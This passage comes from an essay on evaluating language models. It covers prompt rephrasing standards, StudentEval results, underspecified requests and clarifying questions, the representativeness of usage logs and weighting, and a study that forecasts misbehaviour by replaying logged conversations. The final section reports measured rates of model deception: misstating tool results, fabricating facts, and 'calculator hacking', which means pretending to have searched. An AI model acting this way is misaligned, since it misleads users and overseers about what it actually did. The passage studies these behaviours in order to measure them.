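| A casual rewording that keeps every detail | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "`average([])` should return 0, not crash" | Yes | No | Yes |
| "this crashes on empty input, fix it" | No | No | If the writer wants 0 |

The version in the middle row leaves out details that help a programmer find the fault but don't change what counts as a repair.

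Under the intention standard, identical prompts can be different tasks. If two people send the same seven-word prompt, but one wants 0 and the other wants an error message, the same repair can't be right for both.

Thakur and colleagues applied the meaning standard when they discarded rewordings that changed the correct answer. Research on search engines offers a precedent for the intention standard. Test collections conventionally contain one query per information need, although studies have found that people produce more than fifty, according to *Generative Information Retrieval Evaluation* (2024). *The "Curse of Knowledge" in LLM Query Simulation* (2026) describes a collection with many variants, UQV100, for which 263 crowd workers read short backstories about someone who needed to find something out and wrote the queries they would use, producing 10,835 queries for 100 backstories. Two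 queries for the same backstory may differ in both meaning and information, but they serve the same need.

### StudentEval

Babe, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) did something similar for programming in *StudentEval*. They collected 1,749 prompts for 48 problems from 80 students who had completed only one programming course. Each student saw a function's name, its inputs and a few examples of correct results, and then described the function in English. Codex, an OpenAI model that writes code, turned the description into a program. The student saw whether the program passed the tests and could then revise the description or move on.

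The students saw examples of what the function should do instead of a written description. *How Beginning Programmers and Code LLMs (Mis)read Each Other* (Nguyen, Babe and colleagues, 2024) explains that students tend to copy written descriptions. In an earlier study of children aged 10 to 17, 32% of the prompts were verbatim copies of the expert's text. Examples give every student the same goal without suggesting any words, though a student can still misread the pattern and describe a different function.

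Each problem has about 36 prompts, but many differ by only a few words because students edited failed prompts and resubmitted them. A uniform average over all 1,749 prompts would therefore give the most weight to students who kept trying. Babe and colleagues instead reported results for four subsets, which separate first from last attempts and successes from failures. The table gives the percentage of generated programs that passed all tests, estimated from 200 programs per prompt. HumanEval is a popular programming benchmark with one expert-written prompt per problem.

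| Model | First attempt, failed (450 prompts) | Last attempt, failed (205) | First attempt, succeeded (187) | Last attempt, succeeded (185) | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 10.9 | 12.4 | 44.8 | 47.4 | 48.1 |
| StarChat-Alpha | 10.1 | 8.8 | 63.6 | 51.1 | 30.0 |
| StarCoderBase | 7.8 | 6.7 | 65.3 | 51.7 | 30.4 |
| SantaCoder | 2.1 | 2.1 | 30.9 | 21.7 | 17.8 |
| Replit-Code | 3.8 | 2.8 | 33.6 | 18.3 | 21.1 |

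These scores are out of date, since all five models date from 2023 or earlier. The large gap between successful and failed prompts also comes partly from the labels, which record whether a prompt had worked with Codex.

The gap between the models in the table still depends on which attempts count. If the table's figures are plain means over prompts, combining the two first-attempt subsets gives StarCoderBase 24.7% and GPT-3.5-Turbo 20.8%. StarCoderBase's lead disappears on the last attempts of students who needed more than one, where it scores 28.1% and GPT-3.5-Turbo scores 29.0%. GPT-3.5-Turbo leads by 18 points on HumanEval, but that benchmark also has different problems, so the students' way of writing can't explain the whole reversal.

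### Missing clues and wrong words

One of the problems is to write a function that adds up a grocery bill with sales tax. In one test, the groceries cost 14.43 and the tax is 7%, which comes to 15.4401, but the expected result is 15.44. A student described the calculation correctly, but the resulting program failed. The student then added a sentence about shortening the result to two decimal places, and the new program passed. Both prompts were meant to describe the same function, but the first didn't specify the number of decimal places.

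Students may fail because they leave out such requirements, or because they state everything but use words the model handles poorly. *Substance Beats Style* (Lucchetti, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested both explanations on the StudentEval prompts.

To test the effect of wording, they marked every reference to 12 programming concepts, such as "string", "list" and "return", in 953 first and last prompts. In each of 65 experiments, they replaced the terms for one concept with other terms that students use and compared the results on two Llama 3.1 models. Most effects were small. Less standard terms sometimes lowered the success rate, but replacing students' loose terms with the standard ones did not reliably improve it.

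Some of the harmful substitutions also changed the meaning. Replacing "list" with "set", which is a different data type in Python, had the largest effect. Replacing "return" with "print" means the program should display a result instead of passing it on. So a substitution that looks like a change of style can still fail the meaning standard.

To track the information in each prompt, teachers of introductory programming listed the *clues* for each of 33 problems. A clue is one piece of information about what the function should do, such as the rounding in the grocery problem. The teachers then recorded which clues students added, deleted or reworded over 303 series of attempts. Students' final prompts succeeded 86% of the time when they contained every clue and 40% of the time when at least one was missing. Students who kept cycling through the same wrong results mostly reworded what they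 had already written, and 90% of the edits in those cycles involved prompts with missing clues.

This is good evidence that information matters more than vocabulary for these students, but the 46-point gap probably overstates the effect of a missing clue. The teachers identified clues partly by looking at what successful prompts contained, so the measure of completeness depends in part on success. Students who included every clue may also have written better prompts in other respects. Lucchetti and colleagues exaggerate when they write that prompts with missing clues "almost always fail", since 40% of the final prompts with missing clues succeeded.

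In some of those successes, an informative function name supplied what the student had left out. A model can therefore use information from everything around the prompt. For a bug report, this means the program's whole code, which may already show what should happen with empty input.

### Rewriting Humanity's Last Exam

Lucchetti and colleagues observed which information students included. An experimenter can also add the information and see how the score changes. Majurski and Matuszek (2026), in *Query Disambiguation via Answer-Free Context*, did this with several sets of questions, including biology and chemistry questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test of expert knowledge. They used a subset that experts had checked and matched with published literature. The procedure had four steps:

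1. A language model removed the answer from the background text for each question.
2. A second model received the question, the correct answer and the edited background. It rewrote the question to fill in background information and state hidden assumptions, with orders not to give the answer away.
3. A judge model compared the old and new versions. It discarded questions that had drifted too far from the original, and those that gave away more of the answer than the original did.
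4. The models under test answered the rewritten question without seeing the background text, and the benchmark's original answer remained the standard for marking.

GPT-5-mini's accuracy on the Humanity's Last Exam subset rose from 13.9% to 37.2%. Rewriting raised accuracy by an average of 13 points across 19 models and all the question sets.

The rise could come from clearer wording or from the added facts. To separate the two, Majurski and Matuszek also gave models the original question together with the answer-free background. Averaged over all the question sets, models scored about 13 points higher on the rewritten questions than on this combination. On the Humanity's Last Exam subset, however, the rewritten questions had no consistent advantage, so much of the gain there probably came from the added facts.

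The controls against leaks are weaker than they look, because the model that rewrote the questions was given the correct answers. One example, from a different question set, originally asked what kind of lasers use zinc sulfide crystals. The rewritten version asks which part of the electromagnetic spectrum these lasers operate in. The answer-free background doesn't suggest that reading, so the rewriter probably took it from the answer. The new question doesn't contain the answer, but it rules out replies such as "solid-state lasers", which the original allowed. When the models under test rewrote the question themselves before answering, the improvement disappeared. Majurski and Matuszek conclude that rewriting and answering need to be separate steps, but it may matter just as much that a model under test presumably didn't have the answer while rewriting.

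By the standards above, the rewritten questions probably keep the question-setter's intention but change the information and sometimes the meaning. The 37.2% therefore estimates how well the model answers people who can explain their questions about as well as a rewriter who knows the answer.

### Whether failing on an incomplete request counts

Many requests leave out requirements, and evaluators disagree about whether to add them. Some want to test the request as the user wrote it. They argue that adding the requirements tests the model in a situation the user is not in, and gives no credit to a model that is good at working out what people want.

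Some evidence suggests that models differ in how well they guess unstated requirements, and that this matters. *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested 60 plausible requirements for three tasks, such as advising travellers. In 41.1% of cases, a model met a requirement at least 98% of the time even though the prompt did not mention it. The figure was 70.7% for requirements about format, but 22.9% for those that apply only in certain situations, such as warning about the weather. The reasoning model o3-mini guessed more requirements than Llama 3.3 70B did. An evaluation that states every requirement would hide this difference. It could also make the task harder, since models in the same study followed each stated requirement less reliably as the list grew.

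The other side replies that failing on an incomplete request is no failure of ability. Suppose 60 of the 100 people who send the short bug request want 0, and 40 want an error message. No single repair can please more than 60 of them, however good the model is at programming. If x is the prompt and a(r, x) is the share of its senders who would accept reply r, the highest expected score without asking is

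$$\max_r a(r,x),$$

which is 0.60 here. A score of 55% on this request would be close to perfect, yet in a table of results it would look mediocre.

Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, provide the most direct evidence for this side. They took programming and database tasks that leading models could mostly solve, and removed or obscured three to five pieces of essential information in each. With full information, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 90.7% of the database tasks and 69.1% of the programming tasks in at least one of three attempts. With the information missing and a tool for asking about it, Claude solved 39.3% and 9.4%. GPT-5.4 fell from 86.0% to 17.3% on the database tasks and from 67.3% to 1.3% on the programming tasks. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the models had the technical ability but lacked the judgement to know when to ask.

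This shows that a model can fail an incomplete request when it would have solved the complete version. It doesn't show how often that happens in ordinary use, because Trinh and colleagues selected tasks that models could almost never solve without asking, and a single unresolved gap was enough to fail a task. In ordinary requests, a model can often recover the missing information. Kim and colleagues varied information and style separately, and found much smaller losses from missing information and hardly any from casual style.

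The dispute is easier to settle for a particular request than in general, because the answer depends on whether the model could have found out what the user wanted. If every similar function in the program returns 0 for empty input, a competent programmer would follow that pattern, and a model that doesn't has made a mistake. If the code gives no hint and the user would accept either repair, the flaw is in the tests, which accept only one. If the code gives no hint but the user does care which repair is made, the model should ask.

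### What the mean describes

Under the meaning standard, an evaluator has to remove the short bug request from the list of phrasings. The mean then applies only to people who say clearly what they want. The information standard also removes the one-line version that asks for 0. It leaves only differences of wording, order and tone, so it suits an evaluator who wants to know whether style alone affects a model.

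The intention standard keeps all of these requests. The mean can then describe the whole population of users, but it depends heavily on how often they leave something out. Lucchetti and colleagues' final prompts succeeded 86% of the time when complete and 40% when incomplete. At those rates, the mean is 81% if nine requests in ten are complete and 49% if only two in ten are. An evaluator who uses this standard should therefore report both success rates alongside the weighted mean, so that readers can tell whether a low mean comes from the model or from the requests.

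The intention standard also requires evidence of what the writers wanted. In StudentEval, the examples provide this evidence. For a message from a usage log, the evaluator has to infer the intention from the rest of the conversation or from what the user did next. An evaluator who shortens a complete report but keeps the original tests assumes that someone who wrote the short version would want exactly what the long one specifies.

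### When the right reply is a question

Most benchmarks give the model one message and grade its response, so a model that asks a sensible clarifying question fails. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026), a paper on software agents, proposes that asking is appropriate when plausible readings of the request would require different behaviour. The bug request is such a case, because one reading requires 0 and another requires an error message.

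An evaluator can't detect such requests by running a model several times and comparing its answers alone. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) tried this on MBPP, a set of short Python tasks, after making the descriptions incomplete. For 50.3% to 73.0% of the tasks, depending on the model and setting, all ten programs the model wrote behaved identically. These programs followed the same reading of the description, so comparing them didn't reveal that other readings existed.

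An evaluation that allows questions must also supply answers. In *SWE-Clar* (2026), a second model plays a client who knows the complete requirements, and a third checks the client's replies before the coding model sees them. The coding model gets one score for how well it understands the requirements after its questions and another from acceptance tests on the finished software, so poor questioning can be distinguished from poor programming. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports that interaction improved performance on incompletely specified programming tasks by up to 74% compared with no interaction.

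A model could also raise its score by asking about everything. Trinh and colleagues guard against this by measuring precision, the share of questions that address a real gap, and recall, the share of gaps that the questions resolve. They combine the two as

$$\text{Ask-F1}=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}.$$

A model that resolves four of five gaps with 50 questions, only four of them relevant, has a recall of 80% and a precision of 8%, so its score is 14.5%.

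Recent models still rarely ask clarifying questions, and the ones they ask are often about the wrong thing. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tests agents that operate a computer for simulated users. On tasks that call for information, GPT-6 Astra asked a clarifying question in 23.0% of cases and Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%, while no other model exceeded 5%. Over all models and tasks, only 24% of the questions were about a requirement the user had left out, and 53% were about one the user had already stated. Of the simulated users' answers, 78% added details that were not in the task and 9% contradicted it, so a model that asks a question may score low because of the answer it received.

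The evaluator also has to decide how much weight to give to interrupting the user. If 60 of 100 people want 0 and 40 want an error message, asking could raise the number of satisfied users from 60 to nearly 100, which is probably worth one short question each. If 95 want 0, the same question interrupts all 100 people to help five, and the evaluator may reasonably give a higher mark to a model that makes the repair and mentions the assumption.

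## Whose use to count, and whether weights should follow it

An evaluator who wants weights that match real use needs a usage log to estimate how often users leave out a requirement, or want 0 rather than an error message. Several such logs exist, and they would give very different weights.

### Who is in the records

Two public datasets hold about a million conversations each. *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) contains chats from people who received free access to GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 after agreeing to have their conversations published. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) comes from a free website where visitors could try 25 models and compare them side by side. A third dataset, *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), contains almost 18,000 sessions in which developers worked with coding agents, which are programs that edit and run code on a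 user's behalf.

OpenAI and Anthropic have far larger logs but publish only summary statistics. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) covers OpenAI's consumer product, and Anthropic's series of Economic Index reports covers Claude.

| Record | People in it | How the data were collected | Mostly missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | 204,736 internet addresses, April 2023 to May 2024 | Free access in exchange for consent | People who use a chatbot through an ordinary account |
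| LMSYS-Chat-1M | 210,479 addresses, April to August 2023 | Free website for trying and comparing models | People with no interest in testing models |
| SWE-chat | Developers of 707 public code repositories, to September 2026 | Developers opt in to a tool that logs their sessions | Private company code and abandoned sessions |
| OpenAI's study | Adults on ChatGPT's consumer plans, to July 2025 | Software classifies a sample of the company's log | Minors and business accounts |
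| Economic Index | Users of Claude.ai, February 2026 | Anthropic samples its own log | People who reach Claude by other routes |

Programming's share of use differs widely between the two companies' records. It accounts for 4.2% of ChatGPT messages, according to National Review's report on OpenAI's study, while computer and mathematical tasks make up 35% of Claude.ai conversations, according to the Anthropic figures in *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The companies use different categories, and one counts messages while the other counts conversations, but that probably can't explain a 31-point gap. If a model scored 20 points lower on programming than on everything else, weighting programming at 35% instead of 4.2% would lower its mean score by about six points.

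The creators of both public datasets warn about who contributed the conversations. Zhao and colleagues ran WildChat on Hugging Face, a site for AI developers, and suspect that anonymity attracted users with something to hide. People also shared the link on Reddit. At least one of two automatic classifiers flagged 10.5% of users' messages as toxic. Creative writing and similar help made up 62% of a sample of English conversations. Zheng and colleagues describe most of their users as hobbyists and researchers who wanted to try the latest models. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) describes the conversations in Zheng and colleagues' dataset as evaluation sessions in which people probe the models.

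Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, compared a later and larger release of WildChat with the private log of Microsoft's Bing Copilot, a mainstream chatbot. Among people active on ten days or fewer, creative writing took up 3.5% of conversations on Copilot and 21.6% in WildChat. For programming the shares were 5.1% and 14.5%, and for travel 3.2% and 0.6%. Overall, WildChat's users most resembled the heaviest users of Copilot. The later months of WildChat also contain floods of prompts with identical templates, which appear to come from programs using the free service for bulk work.

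SWE-chat's main gap is that it may miss failed sessions. The logging tool stores a session when the developer commits code (adds it to the project's permanent history), so a session may leave no trace if the developer throws the agent's work away. A language model rated the recorded sessions for success from 0 to 100, with a mean of 73.2. The share of abandoned sessions can't be determined from the log, but Baumann and colleagues calculate that the true mean would be 65.9 if 10% of all sessions were abandoned failures scored zero, and 51.2 if 30% were.

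Researchers change the population again when they clean the data. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions*, kept only the English part of WildChat (46%) and removed immediate refusals and chats tagged as adversarial, explicit or unclassifiable. That is sensible for a study of ordinary failures, but the resulting rates describe English-speaking users with acceptable requests. Kim and colleagues noticed that text in a user's turn doesn't always come from the user, and went from 5,851 SWE-chat sessions to 718 opening prompts by users. An evaluator who skipped this step might give most of the weight to text that no user typed.

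### One user with ninety requests

Even with a perfect log, the evaluator must decide what to count, such as requests or users. Suppose a product has ten users. One sends 90 requests, and half of them succeed. The other nine send 10 requests each, and 80% of those succeed. Of the 180 requests, 45 + 72 = 117 succeed, so the success rate averaged over requests is 0.65. Averaged over users, it is (0.5 + 9 × 0.8)/10 = 0.77.

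If user u sends n(u) requests with success rate s(u), and there are U users, the two means are

$$\theta_{\text{request}}=\frac{\sum_u n(u)\,s(u)}{\sum_u n(u)},\qquad \theta_{\text{user}}=\frac{1}{U}\sum_u s(u).$$

The heavy user has half the weight in the mean per request and a tenth in the mean per user. The mean per request is lower than the mean per user whenever users who send more requests tend to succeed less often. This follows from the earlier covariance identity, with users as the strata.

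On Bing Copilot the relationship seems to be reversed. Hicke and Tomlinson found that people who were active on more days completed more of their tasks, for almost every kind of task. Averaging over requests would therefore give a higher completion rate there than averaging over users. The evidence is weak, though, because a language model judged whether each task was complete, and two human annotators who checked a sample agreed only 62% of the time. Vague requests often got the label "incomplete", so the measure may partly reflect how clearly people ask.

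Whether an evaluation counts conversations or people matters because use is very unequal. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026) draws on the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. The mean was 162 conversations per person and the median was 60. A quarter of the participants had 15 or fewer, so the less active half contributed at most 12% of all conversations. That half would get 50% of the weight if every person counted equally.

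Programming data have the same problem at the level of projects. About 16% of SWE-chat's sessions come from one repository, owned by Entire, the company that makes the logging tool. If all 707 repositories were weighted equally, that repository's share would be 0.14%.

Messages and conversations are also different units. In WildChat, only 3.7% of conversations have more than ten turns (a turn is one message and its reply), but these contain at least 16% of all turns. Chatterji and colleagues classify messages, while Roy Chowdhury and Garimella classify whole conversations. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) computes each person's mix of topics, then averages over people. Hicke and Tomlinson give equal weight to each day on which a user was active. All of these are legitimate descriptions of use, and an evaluator who borrowed weights from one of them would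 also adopt its unit.

The unit to average over should depend on the claim the evaluation is meant to support. An operator who wants to know how many bad replies the service will produce next month needs the mean per request. A company deciding whether to give the product to all its employees may care more about how well it will work for a randomly chosen employee, which is the mean per user.

### How much prompts shift within one log

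Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, studied how prompts vary within WildChat. Their framework, called LENS, uses the opening prompts of English conversations and divides them in three ways:

- By time: 12 consecutive periods of roughly a month.
- By user group: early, middle or late arrivals, who send few, some or many prompts a day.
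- By place: nine regions, including California, Paris and Tokyo.

They then formed 192 pairs, each with training prompts from one part of the log and test prompts from another. The two parts differed by time in 64 pairs, by user group in 56 and by place in 72.

They measured the shift within each pair with several statistics, and MAUVE was the best at separating real shifts from random variation. MAUVE uses an embedding model to turn the prompts into lists of numbers, groups the lists into clusters and compares how common each cluster is in the two sets of prompts. A value near 1 means the sets are alike, and a value near 0 means they hardly overlap.

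To measure the effect on performance, Seegmiller and Preum trained two copies of the same small model for each pair. They trained one copy on the training prompts and the replies OpenAI's models had given, and the other, which they call the oracle, on prompts from the same part of the log as the test prompts. GPT-4o then compared the two copies' replies to the test prompts. The table gives averages over three base models, two from the Qwen2.5 family and one from Llama 3.

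| Comparison | MAUVE | Mismatched copy lost | Mismatched copy won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random samples of the log | 0.96 | not tested | not tested |
| Different times | 0.54 | 44% | 37% |
| Different user groups | 0.61 | 87% | 2% |
| Different places | 0.05 | 88% | 1% |

The paper describes the overall result as a large performance drop, with an average loss of 73%. That figure is the share of comparisons the mismatched copy lost, not a fall in accuracy. A model can lose most comparisons by a small margin each time, so the study does not estimate how many points a benchmark score would fall. For different times, the disadvantage is modest, since the mismatched copy lost only about 54% of the comparisons that had a winner.

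The size of the shift also doesn't predict the losses well. Prompts from different user groups were more alike than prompts from different times, yet the loss rate across groups was twice as high. The test design probably explains part of this. In the tests over time, the oracle was trained on everything up to the test month, so its training data covered much of the same period as the other copy's. In the other tests, the oracle was trained only on data from the target group or place. Heavy users also tend to reuse templates. Seegmiller and Preum kept the test prompts out of the training data, but near-copies from the same person could remain, and the oracle would then have been trained on prompts almost identical to the test prompts.

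The MAUVE values are the more useful result for an evaluator choosing weights. Even within one service and one language, prompts differed greatly between months and between regions. Some of that variation may come from fashions among a few users. In *WildVis*, Deng, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found a distinct cluster of WildChat conversations asking for prompts to use with the image generator Midjourney, and one of the LENS paper's examples of change over time is such a request.

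### The argument for usage weighting

The argument for *usage weighting*, which takes the weights from records of real use, is short:

1. People who choose a model read its score as a forecast of how often it will give users what they ask for.
2. Over any period, that rate is the number of successful requests divided by the number of all requests.
3. If we sort the requests into kinds, the rate equals the sum of each kind's share multiplied by its success rate.
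4. An evaluation with other weights forecasts a different number, except where the errors happen to cancel.
5. The weights should therefore match the shares in use.

Steps 2 to 4 are arithmetic, so a critic has to dispute the first step or the inference from recorded use to future use. The first step holds for a company that wants to know how a chatbot will do with its customers. It doesn't hold for a government that wants to know whether a model *can* help with a dangerous task, or for a researcher who wants to know whether punctuation affects models' answers, because neither needs a forecast of ordinary use. The argument also assumes that every success is equally valuable, and the objection about rare but grave requests disputes this.

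### What a log can't supply

People stop asking for things that don't work, so a log of their requests can make a model look better than it is. Suppose users send 50 easy requests a week, of which 90% succeed, and 50 hard ones, of which 30% succeed. The success rate is 60%. If disappointed users then send only 25 hard requests a week, the rate rises to 70%, although the model hasn't improved.

Disappointment may have led people to ask Bing Copilot for less help finding websites. These requests fell from 5.3% to 1.7% of conversations within six months in 2024, and regular users made fewer of them over time. In WildChat, this kind of request had the lowest completion rate among occasional users, at 62%. But Hicke and Tomlinson attribute most of the changes in Copilot's mix of requests to new users with different habits, so disappointment can be only part of the explanation.

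The 70% figure correctly forecasts the rate that users now experience, but it is a poor guide for a developer deciding what to improve, or for a customer choosing a new model that might handle the hard requests well. An evaluator can partly correct for this by using weights from before people gave up on those requests. For requests that nobody ever sent, the only remedy is to ask people what they would use a better model for. This objection to usage weighting is the most serious one, because a larger or cleaner log would not fix the problem.

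Another objection is that outsiders can't check private logs. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella complain that company reports impose fixed categories, guess users' demographics from their names, and release only summaries, which nobody else can re-analyse. An evaluator could still use the published shares as weights and find prompts for each category elsewhere. In OpenAI's study, three topics (practical guidance, seeking information and writing) cover nearly 80% of conversations.

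Such categories are very broad, however. "Practical guidance" includes questions about both symptoms and religious practice. If the evaluator fills it with prompts from WildChat, the category will have the right weight but possibly an unrepresentative mix of prompts. Donated histories like those of the 1,252 participants are easier to check, but the donors are paid online workers, two thirds of them men, and no more representative of all users than WildChat's visitors. A company could also let an outside auditor recompute the shares without publishing any messages, which would at least check the arithmetic and the classification.

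Usage shares also change over time: simple factual lookups fell from 62.4% of Copilot conversations to 49.2% over the six months. If a model scored 20 points higher on lookups than on everything else, its usage-weighted mean would have dropped by 2.6 points with no change in the model. Individual habits hardly changed, so an evaluator might anticipate some of this drift by tracking who is joining the service.

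Drift makes comparisons over time hard to interpret. In the April 2026 release of SWE-chat, 44.3% of the code that agents produced survived into the developers' commits, and in the September release 59.4% did. The agents may have improved, but some of the increase could come from different developers and tools. Between the two releases, the number of repositories grew from 205 to 707, and the share of sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, fell from 85% to 69%.

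The usual remedy is the one used for consumer prices, where statisticians fix a basket of goods to compare one year with the next and revise it from time to time. An evaluator can likewise label the weights with a date, keep them fixed while comparing models, and publish results under both old and new weights whenever they change. A company with recent traffic can also measure the error directly, as OpenAI has done for its own forecasts.

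### Rare requests and small groups

The most common moral objection to weighting by usage is that rare requests can carry the gravest harm. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 0.05% of users' messages in WildChat for self-harm, and 863 of the million conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M. Both figures may be too low, since Zheng and colleagues found that the tool misses much harmful content. If a model handled every flagged message in WildChat disastrously, its usage-weighted mean would fall by 0.05 points on a 100-point scale. A random sample of 1,000 WildChat messages would have a 61% chance of containing none of the flagged ones.

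The forecast of the success rate is still right in this case, but the success rate is the wrong thing to forecast. One remedy is to weight by *stakes* as well as by use. If c(k) is the cost of one failure on a request of kind k, the weight becomes

$$w(k)=\frac{p(k)\,c(k)}{\sum_j p(j)\,c(j)}.$$

With these weights, the model with the higher mean has the lower expected harm from failure. But no log contains a measure of how harmful each failure is. Suppose self-harm messages make up 0.05% of use. If a failure on one of them is 100 times as harmful as a failure on any other message, these messages get 4.8% of the weight. At 1,000 times they get 33%, and at 10,000 times 83%. Reasonable people could defend any of these multiples, and an evaluator who picks one makes a moral judgement that most readers of the final mean won't notice.

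A rough judgement of how much worse one failure is than another is sometimes enough to choose between models. Suppose model A succeeds on 90% of ordinary messages and 50% of self-harm messages, while model B succeeds on 88% and 95%. A leads by two points when messages are weighted by use alone. B leads if a failure on a self-harm message is more than about 89 times as bad as an ordinary failure. Someone who thinks it is at least a thousand times as bad can choose B without deciding on an exact ratio.

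In a single stakes-weighted mean, enough good replies elsewhere can offset dangerous ones. If that is unacceptable, the evaluator should report the dangerous category separately and set a minimum score for it. The evaluator must also collect prompts for that category deliberately, because a random sample of the log would need about a million messages to yield 500 that concern self-harm.

The mean also barely reflects how well a model serves small groups of users. German accounts for 1.3% of the turns in WildChat, so a model that failed every request in German would lose at most 1.3 points. Counting users instead of requests wouldn't help much, since a small group would still get little weight. Giving every group equal weight does help, but then the weights depend on how the evaluator defines the groups, as they did with lists of templates.

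The standard categories may also be too broad to show the groups that matter. When Roy Chowdhury and Garimella let an algorithm find topics separately for each country, translation between Urdu and English stood out in Pakistan, and current affairs in Nigeria. Religious questions appeared in both. OpenAI's categories put all of these under general headings, so an evaluator could publish a score for every heading and still miss that a model translates Urdu badly.

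Reporting a separate score for each group avoids most of these disputes about weights. A hospital, a school in Lagos and a software company can each apply their own weights to the same table of results, and a reader who cares about one group can look at that row alone. The evaluator has to test enough prompts in every group, including the small ones, which requires more testing than sampling the log at random. With 400 independent prompts in a group and a success rate of 80%, the standard error is two percentage points.

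The lowest of many group scores will be low partly by chance. If a model's true success rate is 80% in each of 20 groups, and the evaluator tests 400 prompts per group, the lowest score will be about 76% on average. The lowest-scoring group therefore needs a second test with new prompts.

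## Replaying logged conversations with a new model

A usage log can supply the test prompts as well as their weights. The evaluator takes conversations that people had with an old model, deletes one of the old model's replies, and has a new model write a replacement. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) call this method *deployment simulation*. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, they used it at OpenAI to forecast how often an unreleased model would misbehave in ChatGPT, then compared the forecasts with what happened after release.

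### From an old conversation to a forecast

The procedure has five steps:

1. Draw user messages at random from recent traffic, giving every eligible message the same chance. Keep the conversation up to and including the chosen message, and delete everything after it.
2. Have the unreleased model write the next reply, in a setting as close as possible to the real product.
3. Search the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
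4. Fix a grading prompt for each kind of misbehaviour and count how often the grader finds it. This share is the forecast.
5. After release, run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

Suppose someone asked the old model which planet has the shortest year, got an answer and then typed "ok and the longest?" If the first step picks the second message, the new model receives the question, the old model's answer and the follow-up, and replies only to the follow-up.

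Williams and colleagues tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven concern disallowed content, such as harassment or help with violent crime. Most of the other nine concern misleading conduct, such as falsely telling the user that work is going on in the background. GPT-5 Thinking graded only the last reply in each conversation.

The population consists of messages that people sent to the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT between August 2025 and March 2026. It includes only messages from users who let OpenAI use their conversations to improve its models. It excludes temporary chats, OpenAI's own employees, ChatGPT Enterprise, the programming agent Codex, and the API that other companies' software uses to reach the models. For technical reasons, it also excludes every conversation with an attached file. About 1.3 million conversations remained. A company's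 prompts about its contracts or spreadsheets are therefore outside the population, and a larger sample would not include them.

Sampling messages uniformly gives a mean per request, so heavy users count for more. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a safety report published with that model, instead describes sampling conversations uniformly and replaying the final reply of each. A conversation with 40 messages then counts as much as a conversation with one. If a model misbehaves more often late in long conversations, the two methods will produce different rates.

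### How the forecasts turned out

The table gives six of the 20 categories for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies. The forecasts come from GPT-5.4's replies to messages that people had sent to GPT-5.2.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2's rate in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's rate in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating what a tool returned | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
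| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast is closer to the outcome than GPT-5.2's rate in the first three rows and further away in the last three. It was too low by a factor of 21 for *calculator hacking*, which means using the web browser as a calculator while behaving as if the model had run a search. Williams and colleagues accept that errors of this size limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

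Williams and colleagues compared the forecasts with two simpler methods. One uses the deliberately difficult prompts from OpenAI's usual safety reports, which are taken from conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. For nine categories of disallowed content, they could compare how well the simulation and the difficult prompts predicted whether a rate would rise or fall. Over three releases, 13 of these rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of the 13 cases (92%), and the difficult prompts did so in 7 (54%). Across all 20 categories, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of 84% of the changes of that size.

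The 38-point gap rests on few cases, and three of them concern extremism. No model failed any of the difficult prompts about extremism, so those prompts wrongly predicted no change in all three cases. Without extremism, replay was right in 9 of 10 cases and the difficult prompts in 7 of 10. If smaller changes also count, the scores are 17 of 24 and 16 of 24. It is reasonable to care most about large changes, but nobody knows before a release which rates will change by a factor of 1.5. The extremism result still counts against the difficult prompts, because a test that every model passes can't reveal a change.

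Forecast and realized rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, over 60 pairs of category and release. The correlation is probably high mostly because common kinds of misbehaviour stay common. For the 20 GPT-5.4 categories, the published figures give correlations of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for simply repeating GPT-5.2's rates. The typical error is more informative, and OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports a median error of a factor of 1.5.

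The second simple method is to repeat the previous model's rate, and the simulation did not beat it overall. Williams and colleagues had registered a scoring rule and the hypothesis that the simulation would do better. It did better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66). It did better in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in 3 of the other nine. This is roughly what one would expect, because repeating the old rate gives a small error when the rate changes little.

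The verdict also depends on how the scoring rule weights the categories. For rare behaviours, the penalty for forecasting a rate p when the realized rate is θ is approximately

$$\theta\ln\frac{\theta}{p}-\theta+p.$$

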